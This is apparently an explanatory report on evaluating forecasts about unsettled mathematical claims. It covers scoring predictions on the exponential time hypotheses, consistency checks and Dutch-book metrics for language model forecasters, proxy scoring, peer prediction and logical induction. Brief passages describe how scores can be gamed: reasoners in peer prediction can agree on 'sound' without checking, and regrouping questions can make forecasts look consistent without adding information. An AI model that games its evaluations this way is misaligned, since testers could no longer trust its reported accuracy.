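SETH implies ETH, so it can't be the more likely of the two, and Williams's probabilities of 25% for SETH and 70% for ETH respect this. They also determine the probabilities of the three possible cases: 25% that both conjectures are true, 45% that only ETH is true, and 30% that both are false. The forecaster who always says 50% scores better than Williams, but those answers leave no probability for ETH alone being true. They amount to a bet that the conjectures are either both true or both false, which turned out to be correct.

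These scores are very weak evidence about Williams's judgement. If ETH is false, SETH must be too, so the two results amount to a single outcome, to which he gave a 30% probability. Outcomes with a 30% chance happen often. Even a rival certain that both conjectures were false would have given the outcome only 3.3 times the probability that Williams did, far short of the 20 times a tester would need to limit the risk of a false alarm to 5%.

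Counting linked claims separately can also change the verdict on a forecaster. Williams gave 15% to a still stronger variant of SETH, which the same algorithm refutes. Including this variant adds no independent result, but it improves his average Brier score from 0.276 to 0.192. That moves him from worse to better than a forecaster who always says 50%, who would score 0.25.

Williams's list has at least one more separate settled outcome, on whether randomness lets a computer with very little memory solve more problems. Williams gave only 5% to the claim that it does (L ≠ RL). OpenAI proved that it does not, in a set of results that Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Williams's Brier score for this claim is 0.0025, which is excellent, but two separate outcomes are too few to judge a forecaster.

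### The wording of a claim

A small change in wording can decide whether a claim counts as settled. The new exponent, n log log n/√log n, falls behind n extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and constant factors ignored, the two are equal at 65,536 variables, and the new exponent falls to half of n only at 2^256 variables, about 10^77. Someone who gave ETH a 70% probability because 3-SAT looked very hard was wrong about the conjecture but may have been right that 3-SAT is very hard.

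*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results that relied on ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker conjecture. That conjecture is equivalent to the claim that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithm doesn't refute this, because n log log n/√log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0.

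SETH has a similar complication. Seto defines it through k-SAT but paraphrases it as the claim that no algorithm is exponentially faster than trying every choice when conditions can have any length. Brunner and colleagues note that a conjecture like this paraphrase is still open, because the new algorithms need a fixed limit on the length of conditions. Nobody could yet score Williams's 25% under Seto's paraphrase.

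A tester should therefore fix the exact wording of each statement before collecting probabilities. One researcher posted the weaker form of ETH on 27 October, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Weakening a hypothesis in response to a new result is a reasonable way to repair a theory, but a tester who reworded a statement after learning the answer could make almost any forecast look correct.

### Calibration of language models on mathematics

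Researchers have also used a simpler test of language models' calibration on mathematics, in which a model solves a problem and states its confidence in its answer, as in the experiments on training with a Brier penalty. If a model gets 55% of the problems right but states 77% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is 0.22, which is large. It could reduce the error to 0 by stating 55% every time, but its confidence would still not show which answers are more likely to be right.

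A model's confidence in its own answer differs from the probability it assigns to a claim that someone else has chosen. A model can be sure of an answer because it has checked its working, but this is little evidence of how it would judge a conjecture it cannot begin to prove. To measure how well it judges such conjectures, the tester has to choose the claims and withhold the answers.

### Which claims get settled

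Scores on famous conjectures can mislead because some kinds of claim are much easier to settle than others. Emanuele Viola, who believes that P = NP, pointed out that researchers have found more fast algorithms than proofs that none exist. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow replied that this is no surprise, because one algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy, whereas a proof that it is hard must rule out infinitely many algorithms. Claims that a problem is hard are therefore often easier to refute than to prove. ETH, its stronger variant SETH, and L ≠ RL are all claims of this kind, and all remain open.

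The bias can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose 80 of 100 claims of hardness are true. Over ten years, mathematicians refute ten of the false ones and prove one of the true ones. A well-informed forecaster who said 80% for every claim has an average Brier score of (10 × 0.64 + 0.04)/11 = 0.585 on the settled claims. One who said 10% for every claim scores (10 × 0.01 + 0.81)/11 = 0.083. On all 100 claims, the first forecaster would score 0.16 and the second 0.65, but nobody can calculate those scores while 89 claims are open.

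Some claims of hardness are no easier to refute than to prove. The results in Computational Complexity's post include a proof of the unique games conjecture, according to which even approximate solutions to a certain puzzle are very hard to find. A proof can show that finding them is at least as hard as solving other problems by giving one method of translating those problems into the puzzle. A tester therefore can't correct the bias by assuming that all claims of hardness are settled the same way.

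The bias also depends on who is trying to settle the claims. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a draft he had written two years earlier about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and most experts believed that no method could solve the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0. Gasarch agreed, first because many people had tried and failed to find such a method. AI-assisted work refuted the conjecture in October 2026. The human failures had been weaker evidence than they seemed, and a reasoner that learned from decades of human results might misjudge the claims that AI systems settle next.

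OpenAI's results are a selected sample too. Its AI solved 372 open problems, under 10% of those it was given, so it must have been given more than 3,700. If OpenAI had asked another model beforehand for the probability that each conjecture was true, it could have graded only the small fraction of answers that its AI later settled. It could have avoided this bias by asking for the probability that each attempt would succeed within a fixed amount of computing, because the outcome of every attempt would be known.

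Picking memorable examples makes the problem worse. Fortnow complained in 2018 that people who expect P = NP point to past surprises and ignore the many theorems that turned out as expected. He compared this to expecting a lottery ticket to win because other people have won. Judging Williams's whole list by ETH and SETH, which drew attention because their fall was surprising, is a similar mistake.

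### Claims beyond the tester's reach

Some claims are never settled. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that includes basic arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some statements about whole numbers. Even a simple claim can be hard to confirm. Gödel gave the example that, for every n above 1, at least one digit between the nth and the n²th digit of pi is not 0. One counterexample would refute this, but checking one value of n after another can never confirm it.

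Claims about whether a program will ever stop are lopsided in the opposite direction. A tester who settles them only by running the programs can grade only claims about programs that stop, so a reasoner that always says "it stops" gets a perfect score. The tester can instead ask whether each program stops within a trillion steps. This gives a yes or no answer by a known time, but doesn't show whether a program that runs longer will ever stop.

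*P versus NP* is the question of whether a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one. Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists it among the problems that AI has not solved. Williams gave P = NP a probability of 20%, which Fortnow thought was nearly 20 percentage points too high. If someone proves that P and NP differ, Williams will get a Brier score of 0.04 and Fortnow almost 0. Until the question is settled, no score can show whose probability was better.

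To look for signs that skill carries over to harder claims, a tester can group the test questions by how much computing each took to settle. Suppose the successor leads by 0.03 in Brier score on claims that took a minute, by 0.02 on those that took an hour and by 0.01 on those that took a day. The tester then has little reason to expect a lead on claims that would take a year. A steady lead would be more encouraging, but harder claims might need different methods. Gottlob Frege warned in the nineteenth century that examples are a weak basis for generalising in mathematics, because numbers lack the uniformity found in other fields. The successor that learned to try small divisors is better at guessing which numbers are prime, but this gives no reason to trust the probability it assigns to P = NP.

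## Checking forecasts for consistency before outcomes are known

If a reasoner gives 20% to P = NP and 90% to the claim that P and NP differ, at least one of the numbers must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. A *consistency check* measures how far probabilities for related claims violate the rules of probability. A tester doesn't need to know the answers to use one, so it can be applied to a successor before release, even on questions that may never be resolved.

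### The profit a bettor could lock in

If a forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, a bettor can exploit them with a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures the incoherence by the largest total payment the bettor can guarantee, called the *arbitrage metric*. The bets take place in an imagined market whose prices start at the forecaster's probabilities and move as the bettor trades, because at fixed prices the bettor could repeat the bets and win any amount. A bettor who moves the price of a claim from p to q receives ln q − ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it is false, which is the improvement in log score from replacing p with q.

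Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of two candidates, exactly one of whom will win. The bettor moves both prices to 50%. This loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on the winner and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the loser, so the bettor makes 0.041 whoever wins. In general, if the forecaster gives a claim probability a and its negation probability b, the metric is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

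When a and b add up to 1, the expression inside the logarithm is 1 and the profit is 0. For a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the expression is √0.2 + √0.3 ≈ 0.995, and the profit is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the metric reaches this level.

The metric is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 89% and 1% for a claim and its negation also add up to ten points less than 100%, but the profit is larger, at 0.057. Earlier work by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr treated these two inconsistencies as equal, and its scores for different kinds of check had no common unit, whereas profits can be added up across checks.

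If the metric is positive, some consistent set of probabilities would get a better total log score than the forecaster's on those questions, whatever happens, though some of its individual forecasts may score worse. For example, changing 60% and 60% to 50% and 50% worsens the score on the winning candidate but improves the score on the losing candidate by more.

### Ten checks on the models of 2024

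Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Most of the models answered both directly and after written reasoning, which made 15 forecasters in all, counting two versions of GPT-4o. They used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers.

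GPT-4o turned these questions into *tuples*, sets of logically related questions. From "Will A happen?" and "Will B happen?", for example, it wrote "Will both happen?" and "Will at least one happen?" Another model call rejected tuples whose wording did not match the intended logic. The forecasters answered each question without seeing the others. Most answered 500 tuples for each of ten checks, or 5,000 in total, but o1-preview answered only 50 per check because of its cost.

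The table lists the condition each check imposes and the correlation, across forecasters, between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Condition | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
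| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
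| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Even strong models often failed the consistency checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on 58% of the platform tuples.

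The correlations are based on at most 14 forecasters, because Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than always forecasting 50%. With 14 forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 has a 95% interval from about −0.75 to 0.2, so the negative correlations could easily be due to chance. The conditional check's correlation of 0.92 has an interval from about 0.76 to 0.97, and that check also did well on the news questions.

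Some of the correlation simply reflects that better models are better at most things. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks together did only a little better than an exam that has nothing to do with forecasting. (An alternative metric, which measures misfits against the random noise expected in a forecast, reached 0.85 and 0.66.)

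### Newer models and an exhaustive check

These models are now two years old, but the pattern has reappeared in newer ones. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model the past 60 daily returns of an unnamed share, divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, and asked for the probabilities of 14 events built from those ranges.

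One study used a computer to search all possible combinations of bets for the largest sure profit per dollar staked, rather than choosing particular checks. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a return in either range. At those prices, a bettor can buy $1 bets on the fall and the rise for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a $1 bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The sure profit is 3.34 cents across three $1 stakes, or 1.1 cents per dollar.

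*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that if a model passes this search, its probabilities for those answers are coherent, because incoherent probabilities always allow a Dutch book. They could still be as wrong as a forecast of rain on every day of a drought.

The sure profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, the profit measure clearly separated 101 and the Brier score only 32. Consistency can distinguish models with less data because luck in the outcomes doesn't affect it.

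The close agreement may not carry over to other subjects. Nobody can predict much about tomorrow's share price, so a good score on these questions depends mainly on stating sensible frequencies, which also tends to make a forecaster coherent. Some of the models' training data extended past the test dates, which may have affected their accuracy.

The wording of a request can change the result too. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one request, its incoherence almost disappeared. Mentioning that the person asking had a phone battery at 70% significantly increased the incoherence. An upgrade that only groups related questions could therefore make forecasts look far more consistent without adding any information about shares.

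The same method works when forecasts cannot yet be scored. For returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the sure profit from GPT-OSS-120B's answers was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times the profit for next-day returns.

### Repairing the forecasts

If inconsistent forecasters tend to be inaccurate, removing the inconsistencies might make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their modified forecaster receives a question, writes related ones, and gets a probability for each from the original model. It then calculates the consistent prices that the bettor would choose and returns the price for the original question.

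A patched forecaster can still be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Patching averages neighbouring answers, giving about 55% for the question and 65% for the first paraphrase, which still disagree. Repeating the procedure brings them closer, but the cost grows quickly. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, so they patched for only a few of the checks. The table shows their results on news questions after four rounds. Lower numbers are better throughout.

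| Patched for | Negation violations | Paraphrase violations | Conditional violations | Average of all ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

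All four patches improved results on the checks they targeted, but two did harm that testing only those checks would have missed. Patching for negation cut negation violations by almost 90%, but it also doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Patching for paraphrase or expected evidence made the forecasts somewhat more accurate.

The average over all ten checks tracked the Brier score better. It fell for the two patches that improved the score and rose for the two that worsened it. Four variants of one small model are weak evidence, but they suggest that a developer who tunes a system on some checks should reserve others for testing.

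### Consistency without knowledge

A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. One who answers 50% to every question gives a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, gives paraphrases the same probability, and never rates a claim as more likely than its consequences. These answers also pass the expected-evidence check, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. In all, they pass seven of the ten checks, though they contain no information about the questions. A patch that pulled a model's forecasts towards 50% could therefore improve its results on most checks while removing information from the forecasts.

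A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 0.5 fails only the "but", conditional and double conditional checks. In the conditional check, the probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both. The product is 0.25, but the forecaster gives 0.5 to the combined event, which is a violation of about 0.07. These three checks also had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. A check is probably more informative if an ignorant forecaster cannot pass it by repeating one number.

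However, a slightly cleverer forecaster can pass all ten checks without using any information about the world, by treating every basic question as the toss of a separate fair coin. It gives 50% to each event, 25% to both of two events happening and 75% to at least one of them.

Conversely, a well-informed forecaster can fail a consistency check. If it gives 90% to an event and 20% to its negation, its violation is 0.02, twice the level that counts as failure. If the event happens, its Brier scores on the two questions are 0.01 and 0.04, while a forecaster that always gives 50% scores 0.25 on both.

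Testers can also check only the logical relations they know about. Some are obvious, such as that a claim and its negation can't both be true, but others have to be proved. For example, until someone proved that the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies the ordinary one, testers had no basis for faulting a reasoner who gave the strong form the higher probability.

### Training for accuracy, consistency or both

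Training on outcomes alone can make a model more consistent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, mainly on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. They rewarded accuracy and a good Brier score but not consistency. They then applied the ten checks to questions about events up to 2028 that Paleka and colleagues had released for this purpose. Violations fell by 15% on average and by 75% on the "and" check, but rose by 46% on the negation check. The model had become more accurate on questions with known answers, yet a tester who relied on the negation check would have rejected it.

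In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) aimed for both consistency and accuracy. They start from the problem that a simple repair to inconsistent forecasts can make one of them less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest repair is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it wrong. The probabilities alone don't show which forecast is mistaken, but the reasoning behind them might.

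Their system therefore takes a question and has a language model write related ones, such as its negation and stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1, with access to a search engine, forecasts each question and explains its reasoning. A smaller model then reads the whole group, about seven questions on average, and revises the probabilities. Its training penalises a poor Brier score, inconsistency, and large departures from the original forecasts.

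On 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares this result with simpler methods and with versions of the system with one component removed. The last column covers questions whose probabilities should add up to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
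| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Two methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. Removing the penalty for inconsistency barely changed accuracy, while removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. The accuracy therefore seems to come from training on outcomes and reading the evidence rather than from requiring consistency. The full system was more accurate than a plain average of ten forecasts, but the difference could be due to chance.

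Weaker forecasts on negated questions may help to explain why patching for negation harmed GPT-4o-mini. A consistent forecaster gets the same Brier score on a question and its negation, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and a worse 0.176 on their negations. If GPT-4o-mini had a similar weakness, reconciling its two answers would often have pulled the better one towards the worse.

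Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models directly for consistency across related answers. They would keep a separate training goal for correctness, because a model trained only for consistency could learn a trivial solution, such as answering 50% to every question.

### Scoring against other people's forecasts

A tester who cannot wait for outcomes can replace them with the forecasts of a crowd or a group of trusted experts. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, work out when this is legitimate. They take the Brier score and put a stand-in forecast, the *proxy*, where the outcome would be. If the proxy averages m and a forecaster who cannot see it reports q, the expected penalty is

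(q − m)² + the variance of the proxy.

The forecaster's best report is therefore m. Honesty is the best strategy exactly when the proxy is *unbiased*, meaning, for example, that it averages 70% among events with a true probability of 70%. Random errors in the proxy don't change which report is best, because they add the same expected penalty to every report.

An actual outcome is an unbiased but very noisy proxy for an event's true probability, because it equals 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. A good crowd forecast varies less, so telling two forecasters apart may take fewer questions when they are scored against it.

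Witkowski and colleagues tested scoring forecasters against a proxy for the outcome, using 98 geopolitical questions and 426 forecasters from a forecasting tournament in 2013 and 2014. The proxy was the crowd's average forecast, moved away from 50% by a fixed formula that turns 70% into about 84%. Scores against this proxy predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores against real outcomes did.

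That test compared individuals with a crowd that knew more than most of them. A successor may instead know more than its judges. In the earlier example, each day's chance of rain is either 90% or 10%. Suppose the judges cannot tell which and always say 50%. They are calibrated but not an unbiased proxy, because they still say 50% on days when the chance is 90%. A successor that knows the true chance gets a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16 every day, while a predecessor that says 50% gets none. The proxy therefore ranks the predecessor higher, although real outcomes would favour the successor.

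The same can happen with any judges who miss something that the successor knows. Under this rule, a forecaster who copies the judges gets the best possible score, and the successor loses points whenever it correctly disagrees with them. Pushing the judges' average forecast away from 50% helps if they are merely too cautious, but not if they lack the information. A tester could measure the judges' bias on settled questions, but would have to assume it stays the same on open ones. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, so a panel of human experts is a doubtful standard for judging their successors.

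### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* does not require trusted judges. It scores each participant by how well their report predicts another participant's report. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed one such method in 2005.

Suppose two reasoners check a proof that has a 50% chance of being sound, and each gets the right impression 80% of the time. If one thinks the proof is sound, the chance that the other does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first thinks it is flawed, the chance that the other thinks it is sound is 0.32. A tester therefore treats a report of "sound" as a 68% forecast that the other will say "sound", and a report of "flawed" as a 32% forecast. It then uses the Brier score to compare this forecast with the other's actual report. If the other reasoner is honest, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218. A false report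 adds (0.68 − 0.32)² = 0.130 to that penalty, so each reasoner does best by reporting honestly when the other does.

The tester has to know how often proofs are sound and how reliable the reasoners are, and each reasoner has to expect the other to be honest. If both always say "sound" without checking the proof, each gets a penalty of only 0.32² = 0.102, less than half the penalty for answering honestly. Neither can gain by changing its answer alone. Witkowski and colleagues note that their crowd proxy has a similar weakness when forecasters are paid according to it, and that evidence on whether people exploit such schemes is mixed.

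A better reasoner can score worse even when everyone is honest. If a successor finds a subtle flaw that ordinary checkers always miss, it receives a penalty of 0.68² = 0.462 for reporting the flaw, but only 0.102 for calling the proof sound. Using copies of the successor as its peers would remove this penalty, but the copies would probably share its mistakes and could agree on a false answer without intending to deceive.

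## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

The logical induction criterion covers every betting strategy that an efficient program could follow against the reasoner. The betting goes on forever while a separate process proves more and more theorems. Unlike a consistency check, the criterion doesn't depend on a tester's list of logical relations. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the criterion and constructed an algorithm that meets it.

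*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example of where such probabilities might help. Suppose two programs play a game and can read each other's code. If one program can prove that the other will cooperate, it can safely cooperate too. If it has found no proof either way, it needs a probability, and logical induction describes precisely how that probability should change while the search for a proof continues.

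### Prices, theorems and worlds

The reasoner in this framework writes down its probabilities every day, forever. Each day's *belief state* is a finite list of mathematical sentences with a probability for each, and any sentence not on the list has probability 0. A program must be able to compute the whole sequence of belief states. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the sequence to a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a new column each day. Writing the beliefs down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but have to count if the row of 1s is long.

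The reasoner's probability for a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), serves as a price. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, the reasoner must buy or sell shares in φ for 75 cents each on that day. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

A *deductive process* supplies the proofs. Each day it releases a finite set of sentences (D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on) that contains all the earlier sets. For example, Dₙ might hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. The process could also be a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

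Some sentences have neither a proof nor a refutation, so shares in them may never pay out. The framework values such shares using *worlds*, each of which labels every sentence true or false. This report calls a world *plausible* on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and handles "not", "and" and "or" correctly. No plausible world makes both φ and "not φ" true. But until the process releases "1 + 1 = 2", or sentences that imply it by these simple rules, some plausible worlds make it false. The set of plausible worlds shrinks as the theorems accumulate.

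Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) explain in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that a market that paid out only on proof would forecast whether a sentence is provable, not whether it is true. If the axioms settle neither φ nor "not φ", shares in both would be worthless. But in every plausible world exactly one of the two is true, so one share in each is always worth $1 in total.

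### Traders

A *trader* has a strategy for each day. The strategy for day n is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day's and gives the number of shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences. The formula may add, multiply, take the larger of two numbers and perform a restricted kind of division, but its orders can't jump when a price changes slightly.

A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out the trader's strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly for convenience. A stricter limit on the traders would give reasoners that run faster but learn fewer patterns.

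Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2", sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture. The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47. The seller of a share owes $1 if the sentence is true. The table shows what the trader gains or loses in each kind of world.

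| "1 + 1 = 2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the shares | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $3 | +$0.53 |
| true | false | $4 | +$1.53 |
| false | true | −$4 | −$6.47 |
| false | false | −$3 | −$5.47 |

At first all four rows may be plausible, and the trader could lose $6.47. Once the deductive process releases "1 + 1 = 2", only the top two rows remain plausible, and the trader gains at least 53 cents.

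A trader can profit without knowing any mathematics. One strategy compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it trades a tenth of a share in each and gains 1 cent, whatever φ means. A strategy that corrects a single kind of inconsistency is enough to improve the prices, whereas many methods for combining expert advice need a forecast from every expert.

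### Exploitation and the exact criterion

After n days, a trader holds some cash, possibly a negative amount, and some shares. Each plausible world gives this portfolio a value, which is one assessment of the trader's *plausible net worth*. If Tᵢ is the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received, the full set of assessments is

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, and W is any world plausible on day n }.

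The trader *exploits* the reasoner if this set is bounded below but not bounded above. In other words, there is some fixed amount that the trader never risks losing more than, but no limit to what it might gain. The criterion is then:

*A computable sequence of belief states satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process.*

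A sequence that satisfies the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

In the simplest example, a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose the deductive process releases the sentence on day 100. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, so after 99 days the trader could have lost $49.50. From day 100 on, it is true in every plausible world, and each share is worth $1. The trader's net worth is $50 on day 100 and rises by 50 cents a day without limit. The trader exploits the reasoner because it makes this unlimited gain without ever risking more than $49.50.

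A trader can also exploit prices even if the process never proves any of the sentences it buys. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader has gained at least $5. If the prices stay the same, the trader can keep buying and exploit the reasoner.

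The upper limit applies even to gains that a trader would make only in the most favourable plausible world. Suppose the price of φ approaches zero although the axioms don't refute it. A trader can buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It spends less than $1 in total, but the value of its shares grows without limit in worlds where φ is true. Under the criterion, therefore, the price of a sentence that the axioms don't refute can't approach zero.

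The lower limit excludes traders who win by raising their stakes. If a price keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy 10 shares at the low price and sell them at the high one, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. The trader profits every round, but the amount at risk grows without limit, so this doesn't count as exploiting the reasoner. A trader who never holds more than one share does count, because they gain 20 cents a round and never risk more than 40 cents.

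### Why traders must react continuously

A program computes the prices, and arithmetic can express statements about what programs output, so some sentences of arithmetic are about their own prices. For any day n, there is a sentence χ that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents. A share of χ is therefore worth $1 if its price that day is below 50 cents, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a trader could buy one share of χ whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. It would gain at least 50 cents at any price. There is a sentence like χ for every day, so the trader could place one such bet, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then place another. It would never risk more than 50 cents beyond its winnings, and its total gains would grow without limit. If the rules allowed this trader, no reasoner could satisfy the criterion for a theory able to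 express such sentences.

The rules exclude this trader because its order jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less and sell one at 51 cents or more, with the order changing smoothly in between. It would buy half a share at 49.5 cents and sell half a share at 50.5, but at 50 cents it would make no trade and so gain nothing. In general, a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price between them.

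Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can read prices. At exactly 50 cents, χ is false and selling is profitable. But a trader who sells at 50 cents must also sell at slightly lower prices, where χ is true and selling loses money. They prove that a logical inductor's prices for a sequence of such sentences approach 50 cents. If the sentences refer to 80 cents instead, the prices approach 80 cents.

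### Finding prices that leave a trader no profit

The algorithm has three parts, which Garrabrant and colleagues call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. MarketMaker sets each day's prices so that one given trader can gain almost nothing. It can do this because it has the trader's formula for the day and can calculate how the trader would respond to any prices.

The proof that suitable prices exist uses *Brouwer's fixed point theorem*. According to this theorem, any continuous rule that sends each point of a solid cube to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point where it was. The cube can have any number of dimensions. Here each sentence in the trader's formula supplies one dimension, which runs from a price of 0 to a price of 1. The rule takes a set of prices and adjusts each one as follows:

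new price = old price + number of shares the trader would buy at the old prices.

Sales count as negative purchases, and the rule replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. The rule is continuous because the trader's strategy is, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader either makes no trade on a given sentence, buys at $1 or sells at $0. A share is worth between $0 and $1 in every world, so the trader cannot profit in any of them.

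The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, which a program can't write out in full. MarketMaker therefore searches through finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. It can test each list because it only has to check finitely many combinations of true and false for the sentences in the trade. The search must end because the trader's gains vary continuously with the prices, so rational prices close enough to the fixed point will pass the test. Over all days, the trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so it can't exploit these prices.

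MarketMaker alone isn't a good reasoner. If its one trader buys a share in "1 + 1 = 3" every day at any price, MarketMaker sets the price at $1. That trader loses money, but another trader could exploit the same prices by selling. The algorithm must set prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, without letting foolish traders dominate them.

### Combining every efficient trader

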